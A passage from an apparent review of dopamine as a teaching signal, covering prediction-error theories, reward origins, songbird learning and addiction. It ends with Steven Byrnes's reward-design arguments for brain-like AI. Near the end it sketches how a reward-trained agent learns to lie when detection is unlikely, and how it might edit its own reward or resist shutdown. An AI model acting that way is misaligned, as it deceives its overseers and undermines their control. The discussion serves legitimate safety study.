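### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

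Dopamine neurons may also differ in how they weigh good and bad surprises. Dabney and colleagues (2020) took this idea from artificial intelligence, where some programs learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of just the average.

Suppose a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and one neuron's prediction moves three times as far after a positive error as after a negative error of the same size. The prediction settles at 0.75, where the upward and downward changes cancel on average (3 × 0.25 = 1 × 0.75). The prediction of a neuron with the opposite bias settles at 0.25. A reward of 0.5 then makes the first neuron's firing dip and the second neuron burst. If the reward were always 0.5, both predictions would settle at 0.5, so the spread between neurons carries information about how variable the reward is.

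Dabney and colleagues reanalysed recordings from mice that had received rewards of seven unpredictable sizes. Different neurons switched from dips to bursts at different reward sizes, and those that amplified positive errors tended to switch at larger rewards, as the distributional theory predicts. In a later test, Lowet and colleagues (2025) found that neurons in the striatum represent the variability of a reward as well as its average. Destroying their dopamine supply disrupted information about the variability but not about the average. The distributional theory departs only mildly from the standard theory, because every neuron still signals a reward prediction error.

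### Errors about actions

In the tail of the striatum, dopamine hardly responds to reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to one port if a burst of tones was mostly low and to another if it was mostly high. They measured dopamine release with a fluorescent sensor. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose after rewards and dipped when they failed to come. In the tail, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain.

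The signal in the tail fits an *action prediction error*, which for the action taken is 1 minus the probability of that action in the animal's situation. If a mouse has gone left after a certain sound half the time, going left again gives an error of 0.5. Once it goes left 95% of the time, the error is 0.05.

The dopamine response shrank in this way as the mice learned, and changes in their speed and turning angle didn't account for the decline. The response was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the same movement produced a larger response again. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change the response.

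The signal also affects learning. Mice became more likely to repeat a choice if dopamine release was stimulated in the tail of the striatum as they made it, but not if it was stimulated in the ventral striatum. Mice without the dopamine neurons that supply the tail learned more slowly and never performed as well as the others.

An action prediction error doesn't depend on whether the action was rewarded, so on its own it would strengthen bad habits as readily as good ones. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, reward prediction errors guide the mouse to the right action, and action prediction errors then make that action habitual. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum may carry other signals too, since The Transmitter describes another laboratory's recordings in which it responded to threats and helped mice learn to avoid them.

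### Errors about events with no value

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in the rat nucleus accumbens responds even to surprises that have nothing to do with reward. This counts against the idea that different regions receive different signals, with the accumbens getting the reward prediction error.

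The rats experienced pairs of neutral cues without food. Cue A always came before cue B, and cue C before cue D. At first, every cue caused a burst of dopamine. Over 12 trials the responses shrank, but those to B and D shrank faster and further because A and C had made those cues predictable. A standard reward prediction error would have been zero throughout. Fading novelty could explain why the responses shrank, but not why they shrank by different amounts.

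The researchers then reversed the order, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D returned immediately, although the rats had encountered both cues many times. Changing the pairs, so that A came before D and C before B, also brought the responses back. Dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum showed a similar but weaker pattern in the original task.

The rats did learn these links. After B had been paired with food, they checked the food port more during A than during C. Costa and colleagues didn't manipulate dopamine while the rats learned the neutral pairs, so their experiment doesn't establish that dopamine caused this learning. They do cite earlier work in which briefly activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons affected this kind of learning.

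These findings are a problem for a learner that relies on one number. If a neutral surprise and an unexpected reward both cause a burst of dopamine in the same place, the dopamine reaching the connections there doesn't by itself indicate whether anything good has happened.

### A signal that follows each animal's strategy

In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum of mice from the first day of training. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned water by turning a wheel to bring the pattern to the centre. Thirty of the 40 mice reached at least 70% accuracy, typically after 19 days.

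Some of these mice learned to respond to patterns on both sides. Others learned to respond to a pattern on only one side, such as the left, and made the opposite choice whenever they didn't see one there. This strategy works just as well, because each trial has at most one pattern. A mouse's preference for one side in the first days predicted which strategy it would use weeks later.

A standard prediction error that used all the available information would be the same under both strategies. If a mouse gets water on 80% of trials on each side, a pattern on either side predicts 0.8 of a reward, and the water then produces an error of 0.2. But in mice that had learned only about the left, dopamine responded to patterns on the left but not on the right. Water that followed a pattern on the right still caused a large response, as if the mouse had not expected it.

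Manipulating dopamine with light changed only the associations between patterns and choices that the dopamine signal reflected, and the effects differed from those of a reward. Liebana and colleagues could reproduce their results in a deep neural network only by giving different sets of connections different teaching signals. The one-sided mice presumably used another signal to learn what to do when no pattern appeared, since dopamine in this region carried no prediction about that case.

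### Whether diffuse release can deliver several numbers

Dopamine can therefore deliver a different number to each of at least a few regions. Delivering many numbers within one region is harder, because the branches of a single dopamine neuron can cover up to 5% of the striatum, and the dopamine they release drifts a short distance and mixes with dopamine from other neurons.

Wärnberg and Kumar (2023), in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, simulated a network learning a four-dimensional movement. Four dopamine neurons each carried one of four errors and released dopamine from ten random points in a cube of striatum, so every striatal neuron received its own mixture of the errors.

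Suppose there are only two dopamine signals, carrying errors of +1 and −1. A striatal neuron that receives 80% of the first and 30% of the second gets a net signal of 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5. Another that receives 20% and 90% gets 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. The net signals have opposite signs even though both dopamine signals reach both neurons.

A random mixture of errors is most useful to a neuron when it gives most weight to the errors that the neuron's own activity affects. In the model, learning also gradually adjusts the connections leading out of the striatum until each striatal neuron mostly affects the outputs whose errors it receives. This effect is called *feedback alignment*. When Wärnberg and Kumar held these outgoing connections constant, learning inside the striatum no longer helped.

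After 5,000 repetitions, the network reproduced the movement closely. When every striatal neuron received the same number, the network did no better than one with no learning inside the striatum. Learning also suffered when dopamine hardly spread, because it reached too few neurons, and when it spread through the whole cube, because the mixtures became identical.

The argument has two weak points. The model assumes that the dopamine neurons already have the four separate errors, and it needs fast signals. When dopamine changed more slowly than the movement, the network did worse than if the striatum hadn't learned at all, although fast processes at the connections could compensate. So diffuse release doesn't rule out a useful vector, but the simulation doesn't show whether the striatum uses one.

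Fruit flies learn about smells in the mushroom body, which is divided into compartments with separate dopamine neurons and output neurons. Each compartment can therefore receive its own scalar signal, as in the artificial networks that broadcast a short error vector. The learning rule also differs from the three-factor rule. Whether a connection changes depends on when the sending neuron is active relative to dopamine, but apparently not on whether the receiving neuron fires.

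Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, modelled this circuit with 20 dopamine neurons. Like Miconi and colleagues, they first used gradient descent to tune the connections that control dopamine. They then fixed these connections and found that the circuit could learn about new smells by dopamine alone, even when it had to unlearn an association or pass the value of one smell on to another.

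One model circuit did not specify in advance what its dopamine neurons should signal. Individual neurons came to respond to different features of the task, and the reward prediction error emerged as a pattern across the whole population. Someone who recorded from only a few of these neurons could easily miss it.

### Looking back for the cause of a reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the idea that dopamine signals a reward prediction error. In their theory, ANCCR, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn what caused it.

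Suppose a light comes on 20 times and a drop of juice follows each time, but the animal also gets 60 drops without the light. Juice follows the light 100% of the time, but only 25% of the drops come after the light. ANCCR starts with the 25% and compares it with how often the light would have come before a drop by chance. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn the result into a prediction of how likely juice is after the light. An advantage is that the animal only has to search its memory when something important happens, instead of tracking the time since every cue that might matter.

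Jeong and colleagues devised 11 tests for which the two theories make different predictions, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. They report that ANCCR's predictions were better on all 11. The table shows five of the tests.

| Test | What a standard prediction error predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained mice get drops of sugar water at random, 12 seconds apart on average | The first drops cause the largest responses | The response grew with experience |
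| The delay between a tone and the sugar changes permanently from 3 to 9 seconds | A smaller response to the tone and a dip at 3 seconds | No significant change and no dip |
| Sugar no longer follows the tone | The response to the tone disappears as the mice stop licking | It remained after they had stopped |
| A second cue appears while the mouse is still waiting for the sugar promised by the first | A dip | A burst, smaller than usual |
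| Light inhibits dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the sugar | The mice don't learn | Every mouse learned |

The first result is especially hard to reconcile with the standard theory. A reward is most unexpected the first time an animal gets it in a given place, so the prediction error should start high and then shrink. Instead, dopamine responses rose in every mouse. The mice also licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't seem to need time to learn that sugar was good.

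### Replies based on what the animal believes

Predictions from temporal-difference learning depend on how states are defined. In the fourth test, the standard model predicts a dip because it treats the second cue as the start of a new trial, and therefore treats the first reward as omitted. The model would not predict a dip if its states tracked both expected rewards.

Jeong and colleagues accept that they can't rule out every possible choice of states, but argue that the freedom to choose states makes the prediction-error theory unfalsifiable. Joe Paton of the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme told The Transmitter that his group, in work then unpublished, could explain most of the same results with prediction errors. Vijay Namboodiri, who led the ANCCR study, replied that animals can't be using a different algorithm for each paper.

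The extra-reward experiment from Uchida's laboratory (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) is more direct evidence against a theory based on the backward figure. Announcing the extra rewards kept the mice's response to the original cue from falling. The theory can't explain this because, in the example, announcing the 60 extra drops with a sound would leave the backward figure for the light at 25%.

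Qian, Burrell and colleagues explain this with *belief states*. An animal often can't be sure which state it is in, so its value estimate is an average over the possible states, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on their study, concludes that the study reaffirms the temporal-difference theory against recent challenges.

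Mah and colleagues also found signs that their rats' dopamine reflected a belief about whether water was coming. The rats waited for water that came after an unpredictable delay, and on 15% to 25% of trials it never came. If 20% of trials are unrewarded and the delay on the others averages 2 seconds, the probability that no water is coming rises from 20% to 65% after 4 seconds of waiting. A signal that water is available is therefore more surprising the longer the rat has waited. Dopamine drifted down during the wait, and its response to the signal was larger after longer waits.

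These results count against ANCCR on extra rewards, where the two theories make different predictions. They don't explain why the first drops of sugar caused the smallest responses, or how mice learned while light was inhibiting their dopamine neurons. The two sides also disagree about whether the dopamine response moves gradually back from the reward to the cue during training, as the standard algorithm predicts. Amo and colleagues (2022) reported this shift, but Jeong and colleagues saw no sign of it.

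### A learning rate without a sign

Dopamine could also be a single broadcast number that controls how much an animal learns from an event, but not the direction of that learning. M in the three-factor rule would then be a learning rate instead of a signed error. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) argues for this, based on experiments with thirsty mice that had no previous training.

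The mice heard a tone and got sweetened water one second after it ended, whatever they did. Over about 800 trials, they learned to start licking before the water arrived, which let them collect it sooner. In the researchers' model, the mouse adjusts its policy directly, as in Williams's REINFORCE. The error is the difference between how quickly the mouse collected the water and how quickly it expected to, and dopamine multiplies the size of the adjustment.

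The mice with the largest dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials ended up with the least preparatory behaviour, such as early licking. The correlation was −0.85, though across only nine mice. If larger responses meant larger positive errors, these mice should have learned the most.

The main experiment tested the sign directly. When a mouse licks early, it already expects to collect the water quickly, so chance variation mostly makes the outcome slightly worse than expected. When it doesn't lick early, the outcome is more often slightly better than expected. Suppose the average error is −0.2 with early licking and +0.2 without it.

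| Extra dopamine on trials | If dopamine is a rate, and doubles | If dopamine is a signed error, and rises by 0.5 | What the mice did |
|---|---|---|---|
| With early licking | −0.2 becomes −0.4, so less early licking | −0.2 becomes +0.3, so more early licking | Licked early less |
| Without early licking | +0.2 becomes +0.4, so more early licking | +0.2 becomes +0.7, which strengthens *not* licking early | Licked early more |

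The stimulation was brief and weak, roughly doubling the natural dopamine response to water. When Coddington and colleagues used longer and stronger pulses on trials with early licking, the result reversed and the mice licked early more often. Some earlier evidence that dopamine acts as a signed error may therefore come from unnaturally strong stimulation.

In another experiment, ten mice saw a flash of light about 750 times, each time followed by dopamine stimulation about as large as a natural reward response. They developed no detectable dopamine response to the flash. The average response was 0.0, with an uncertainty of 0.2, on a scale where water typically produced about 1, so Coddington and colleagues could have missed learned responses as small as the 5% that Campbell and colleagues found.

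*A global dopaminergic learning rate enables adaptive foraging across many options* reports an experiment in a more natural setting, where untrained, thirsty mice moved freely around an arena about two metres across. Six sources delivered water at different intervals, and within the first session the mice divided their visits according to how much water each source gave. A model with one changing learning rate for all six sources reproduced this behaviour. Dopamine in the accumbens followed the learning rate more closely than it followed the errors for individual sources, while dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum did not. Raising or lowering dopamine in the accumbens with light changed how the mice learned, as the model predicted.

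A learning rate in this sense is still a global scalar, at least for the connections in the accumbens. But it can't determine whether a connection strengthens or weakens, so another signal would have to do that.

Mah and colleagues' recordings in rats are evidence against this theory, because dopamine in the same region didn't vary with the rats' learning rate. The task alternated between blocks of trials with small, large or mixed rewards, and the rats learned faster just after a switch. If the learning rate fell from 0.3 to 0.1 later in a block, for example, a dopamine signal that carried the learning rate should have fallen to a third of its size.

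The researchers suggest that training explains the disagreement. Their rats already knew the task well and only had to keep track of which block they were in, whereas Coddington and colleagues' mice were still working out what to do. The foraging study fits this explanation, because its mice were also new to the task. But the experiments also differ in species, task and measure of learning.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

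Some of the accounts predict opposite effects from the same experiment.

| Experiment | If dopamine is a signed error | If it is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Briefly silence dopamine neurons as an expected reward arrives | The animal weakens what it had learned | Learning rate: what it had learned stays the same |
| Add a reward-sized burst on trials that went slightly worse than expected | The animal repeats what it did | Learning rate: the animal does it less |
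| Announce extra rewards with a separate cue | The response to the original cue hardly changes | ANCCR: the response falls |

Three experiments have tested whether dopamine acts as a signed prediction error or as a learning rate. In the first, Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons in rats mimicked a negative prediction error, which supports a signed error. The second, in untrained mice, supported a learning rate, and the third supported a signed error.

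The most useful next step would be to run the first two experiments on the same animals, early and late in training, with stimulation no stronger than a natural response. If dopamine changes from signaling a learning rate to signaling an error as animals become experts, adding dopamine on trials with early licking should reduce early licking at first and increase it later. If the effect has the same direction throughout, training can't be the explanation.

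Recordings alone won't settle whether dopamine carries one useful number or many, because the variation that researchers measure might not affect learning at synapses. A more direct test would replace the natural dopamine signal in part of the striatum with a burst of the same size throughout that region. If Wärnberg and Kumar are right, animals should still learn a simple choice between two actions but have trouble learning to reach accurately in three dimensions.

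Any of these accounts also has to allow for background noise in the dopamine signal. Nicolas Tritsch of McGill University and his colleagues found that dopamine in the striatum fluctuates even when mice sit still with no task. Rewards raised it further, but the fluctuations overshadowed the increase. Tritsch told The Transmitter that this would make it difficult for neurons to learn about rewards from changes in dopamine alone.

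## Where the brain's rewards come from

Every formula for the prediction error contains r, the reward just received, but none explains why juice counts as a reward and salt water usually doesn't. Nobody chose r for the monkey the way engineers choose it when they write a program.

Juice might be rewarding because it meets a bodily need, because the animal prefers it, or because ancestors that liked sweet liquids left more offspring. All three explanations can be true, since evolution could have produced both the preference and the mechanism that measures the need.

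### Reward as a need met

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as water, glucose or temperature, has an ideal level called its setpoint. The *drive* D measures how far the body is from all its setpoints:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

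Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity, h₁* is its setpoint, and n and m are constants that shape the curve. The reward for eating or drinking something is the drive beforehand minus the drive afterward.

The table gives the reward for one unit of food when n = 4 and m = 2.

| Units short of food | Units short of water | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
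| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 2.9 |

The same food is worth less to an animal that is less hungry or very thirsty, and it becomes a punishment once the animal is full. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments that fit this pattern, in which hungrier rats worked harder for food and hunger suppressed sexual behaviour. The formula also implies that animals will prefer a certain amount of food to a gamble with the same average amount. For an animal three units short of food, one certain unit is worth 5, while an even chance of two units or nothing is worth 4 on average, because two units are worth 8.

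Because each reward is a difference between two drives, most of the terms cancel when we add them up, much as Ng and colleagues' potentials did. With a discount factor γ below 1, the return is

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change its starting drive D₀, so it earns the largest return by keeping all its later drives low. Seeking reward and keeping the body stable are then the same task. Without discounting, all the drives except the first and last cancel, so an animal that nearly starved along the way would earn as much as one that stayed well fed. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason animals discount rewards.

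A difficulty is that digestion takes time, whereas dopamine neurons respond to juice at once. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how food will affect the body, and calculates reward from that estimate. In an older experiment that they simulate, thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Those that received it in the mouth learned to peck, but those that received it through a tube into the stomach did not. Yet it took the same amount of water to satisfy an animal by either route.

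Taste is therefore a proxy for how well a food will meet the body's needs, and it can be wrong. Animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, because its sweetness leads the brain to overestimate how much need it will meet. Reward also depends on the body's current state. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine responses that depend on both the taste of salt and the animal's appetite for it.

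### Reward as utility

Economists measure how much someone values a reward by the risks they will take for it, and call the result *utility*. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, measured utility this way in two monkeys. On one day, a monkey had no preference between 0.76 ml of juice for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 0.1 ml and 1.2 ml. If we give 0.1 ml a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1, then 0.76 ml has a utility of 0.5. Repeating the procedure with new gambles filled in the rest of the utility curve, which was steepest in the middle.

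The researchers then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received the outcomes of three gambles without having to choose. In each gamble, the larger outcome was 0.15 ml more than the average.

| Possible outcomes | Surprise when the larger one came | Utility curve | Size of dopamine response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | +0.15 ml | Shallow | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | +0.15 ml | Steep | 1.4 |
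| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | +0.15 ml | Shallow | 0.6 |

The last column is a standardised measure of the change from the neurons' usual activity. The three responses were largest where an extra drop added the most utility. They would have been about equal if they had depended on surprise in millilitres, so r in the prediction error seems to be closer to utility than to volume. Responses to disappointing outcomes showed no significant relationship of this kind across either monkey's neurons, perhaps because the neurons' usual firing rate is already so low that it can't fall much.

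Utility describes what an animal wants but doesn't explain why. The shape of the utility curve is nevertheless a problem for Keramati and Gutkin's formula. Under their formula, an animal below its setpoint avoids risk whatever the amount, but the monkeys preferred the gamble when the amounts were small. Their choices also didn't change detectably with how much they had already drunk that day. The simplest form of thirst reduction doesn't fit these results, though a different drive function might.

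### Rewards shaped by evolution

Evolution favours animals that reproduce, but reproductive success comes too late for an animal to learn from, so it needs rewards that arrive sooner. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the best reward function as the one that gives a particular learner the highest average fitness across the environments it might be born into.

In their main simulation, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for every time step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst, and let agents learn for 75,000 steps with each. The best one was:

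| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | +1.0 | +0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. It includes a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalized thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents that were rewarded too much for quenching their thirst didn't eat often enough.

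The penalty gives an agent with a limited life a reason to drink before it has learned that drinking leads to eating. With unlimited experience, the learning algorithm wouldn't have needed the penalty. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of agents with limited abilities.

A second simulation produced something like curiosity. Food was available only in closed boxes, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life. The best reward function still rewarded opening boxes, so the agent had learned to open them by the time food appeared.

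Evolution and learning also played different roles in the simulations. Water was useful in every environment, so the search built it into the reward function. Each agent still had to learn where the water was, as part of its value estimates, because the location varied.

Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward directly, which evolution can't do. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) instead simulates a population whose members gain energy by eating and lose it by moving. Those low on energy die sooner and have fewer offspring. Each child inherits its parent's rewards for food and movement, with small random changes, and then learns by reinforcement.

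Rewards for food became positive from random starting values. Rewards for movement split into two groups, one slightly negative, like fatigue, and the other strongly positive, even though a love of movement wastes energy. Rewards for nutrient-poor and poisonous foods tended to be unstable. So evolution can misspecify a reward, settling on one that is good enough for survival but a poor match for what the body needs.

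### Does money become a reward?

Money may have only learned *value*, though it is an obvious candidate for a learned reward because evolution can't have prepared anyone's brain for banknotes. If a coin has always bought juice, it acquires value just as a tone that predicts juice does, so getting the coin produces a positive prediction error even though the reward r is zero.

If coins stopped buying anything, their learned value would fade with each failed exchange, but they would stay rewarding if the brain had added them to its reward function. Money doesn't provide clear evidence that brains have anything like a learned reward model. Some people keep accumulating money that they will never spend, but its learned value could stay high because money also brings security and status.

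### How a songbird judges its own song

A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song, usually by the age of 35 days, and then practises until he can reproduce it, at about 90 days old. He gets no food for a good attempt, so his brain has to evaluate the result.

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, tested this in adult birds by making them hear mistakes they hadn't made. A computer played 50 milliseconds of other sound over a chosen syllable on a little under half of the birds' attempts to sing it. Of 125 neurons recorded in the ventral tegmental area, 17 responded to the distortion. Their firing fell by 75% on average after a distorted syllable and rose by 77% when the syllable came through intact. Of 14 neurons the researchers traced to Area X, a region needed for song learning, 13 responded this way.

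The same sounds had no such effect when the birds heard them from a loudspeaker when they weren't singing. The distortion therefore mattered only as a fault in the bird's own singing, not simply because it was unpleasant.

The responses also depended on what the bird expected. In ten birds, the computer distorted one syllable 49% of the time and another 20%. If an intact syllable scores 1 and a distorted one 0, the bird should expect average scores of 0.51 and 0.80, so intact syllables should produce prediction errors of +0.49 and +0.20. Firing after intact syllables rose by 67% and 22%, respectively. The dips after distorted syllables didn't fit this formula, because they were about equal for the two syllables. According to the Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017), birds compare their song with both the template they are aiming for and the quality they predict from recent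 practice.

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six young male birds as they learned their songs naturally. Dopamine in Area X was higher after attempts that were closer to the bird's eventual adult song than his previous 11 attempts, and lower after attempts that were further from it. This held for all 25 syllables studied, except that the rise was not significant for one. Later in the day, the song tended to shift towards the versions that had come with more dopamine.

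This measure is somewhat circular. If dopamine drives learning, the song will end up resembling whatever dopamine favoured, even if the bird is not comparing himself with his tutor. A further analysis helps by showing that, while a bird was adding a feature of his tutor's syllable to his own, attempts that included the feature came with more dopamine.

It is less clear how the brain uses its memory of a song to evaluate singing. *Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) simulated a circuit that receives the tutor's song as input and learns to cancel it out. Afterwards, the circuit is nearly silent when a song matches the tutor's and active when it doesn't, so memorising the song also builds the error signal. A simple reinforcement learning agent trained with this signal learned to copy adult songs. The simulation shows that the mechanism could work, and one version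 matched recordings from adult birds fairly well, but nobody has observed a young bird's brain building its error signal this way.

If this account is right, the finch has something close to a learned reward model, because his brain fits an evaluator to examples and then uses it to train his singing. Unlike the reward models behind chatbots, this evaluator learns from a demonstration rather than from preferences between attempts. It also seems to be partly innate, because Makoto Araki and colleagues found that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learned their foster parents' syllables but kept the timing of gaps typical of their own species.

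### Driving the signal without its usual cause

All these sources of reward have to act through the brain's teaching signal, which can also be triggered without them. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a bar to stimulate their own brains with electric current, even though this gave them neither food nor water. Self-stimulation is a biological counterpart of reward tampering, although the rats relied on experimenters to provide the bar.

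Addictive drugs can do something similar. A. David Redish proposed in 2004 that cocaine adds an amount of dopamine, c, that no prediction can cancel:

δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + c, c)

An ordinary reward of 1 stops producing errors once V reaches 1. With the drug, δ never falls below c, so the value of taking it grows with every dose. If c = 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, each dose adds at least 0.02 to the value, so it rises by at least 2 after 100 doses and 20 after 1,000. This could explain why people keep taking a drug even as the consequences get worse.

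The model also predicts that a drug which always produces a positive error would prevent blocking, the effect in which an animal learns little about a light if a tone already predicts the reward. With such a drug, the animal would always have an error to learn from. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 and found that blocking did occur with cocaine. Campbell and colleagues found similar evidence in mice, where stimulating dopamine fibres raised dopamine less once an odour predicted the stimulation.

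So at least some artificially produced dopamine can be predicted and partly cancelled, which counts against the idea that a drug's value must grow without limit. The simpler claim, that a drug can teach an animal to seek it without meeting any need, doesn't depend on Redish's formula.

People can also resist such a reward before they have ever had it. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, points out that many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. Their innate reward function would give the drug a high reward, but their learned value estimate for taking it is low, and they act on that estimate. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the drug's rewarding effects. Byrnes regards this as a warning for anyone trying to control an agent through its reward, because the agent might edit its reward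 to suit what it already values.

### Byrnes's argument for studying human rewards

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system and a mostly innate "steering" system, which supplies the rewards and is centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks engineers may one day build general AI along similar lines. Researchers focus mostly on the learning system, but the reward function would largely determine such an AI's goals.

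He thinks that most current reward functions would produce a ruthless agent, because they depend only on outward behaviour and its results. Suppose a lie adds 0.5 to the agent's reward and detection subtracts 1. Lying raises the expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below one half, so the agent learns to avoid getting caught. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but a lie that nobody can detect still raises the reward.

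Human beings seem to care about others for their own sake, at least some of the time. Byrnes imagines a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens, whom he could never meet, in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He wouldn't press it, even though nobody would ever find out. He argues that merely thinking about the aliens' suffering would trigger a real negative reward, which would stop him. Since human social instincts can produce concern for others in this way, he concludes that reward functions that do so exist, and that AI designers should find out how they work.

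His proposed mechanism begins with innate detectors for faces, voices and human touch. These train a second detector to recognise signs of a person in the brain's own thoughts. The second detector updates only when the senses confirm that someone is there, but it keeps working at other times. The thought of an absent friend can therefore still cause sympathy, and the friend's absence doesn't train the detector to ignore such thoughts. Part of the human reward function would then be a learned model, as in the songbird.

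This mechanism is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says that it needs much more experimental evidence. Other people have questioned the rest of the argument.

Some neuroscientists object to calling the brain a reinforcement learner. One told Byrnes that the term wrongly implies that reward comes from the environment and that the brain maximises a discounted sum of rewards. Byrnes replies that AI researchers would call a brain-like algorithm reinforcement learning if they saw its code, and that psychologists used the word "reinforcement" long before computer scientists did. This answers the objection to the name, but experiments are needed to determine whether the brain maximises such a sum.

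Another reader asked how Byrnes's proposal relates to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from how they act. Byrnes welcomes many approaches to reward design but doubts that this one solves the problems that worry him. For example, an AI that had learned its own model of the world would still need a way to identify which part of that model represented a person. In his account of innate detectors, he tries to explain how the brain does this.

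In the comments on *Reward Function Design*, one reader recommends goals designed to let people shut an AI down, and notes that these work only if the AI maximises its reward. Byrnes's account of compassion relies on the opposite, because part of the system must stop adjusting before it fits the reward too closely. Another reader suggests that an agent should treat reward as evidence of what is valuable. An agent that knew its reward might be wrong would have a reason to avoid irreversible actions.

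In the framework Singh and colleagues used for their simulations, the best reward function depends on the learner and the environments it will face. A reward that makes people kind might therefore not do the same for a machine with different abilities and experience, and it often fails even among people. Human instincts show that a system trained by reward can develop concern for others, but they don't show that engineers could reproduce it reliably.

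Byrnes also acknowledges a problem with pausing part of the learning. The pause could stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in its reward, but the agent's goals would then depend on what it happened to experience beforehand, and it would have to extend those early lessons to situations nobody had foreseen. He says he has no elegant solution.
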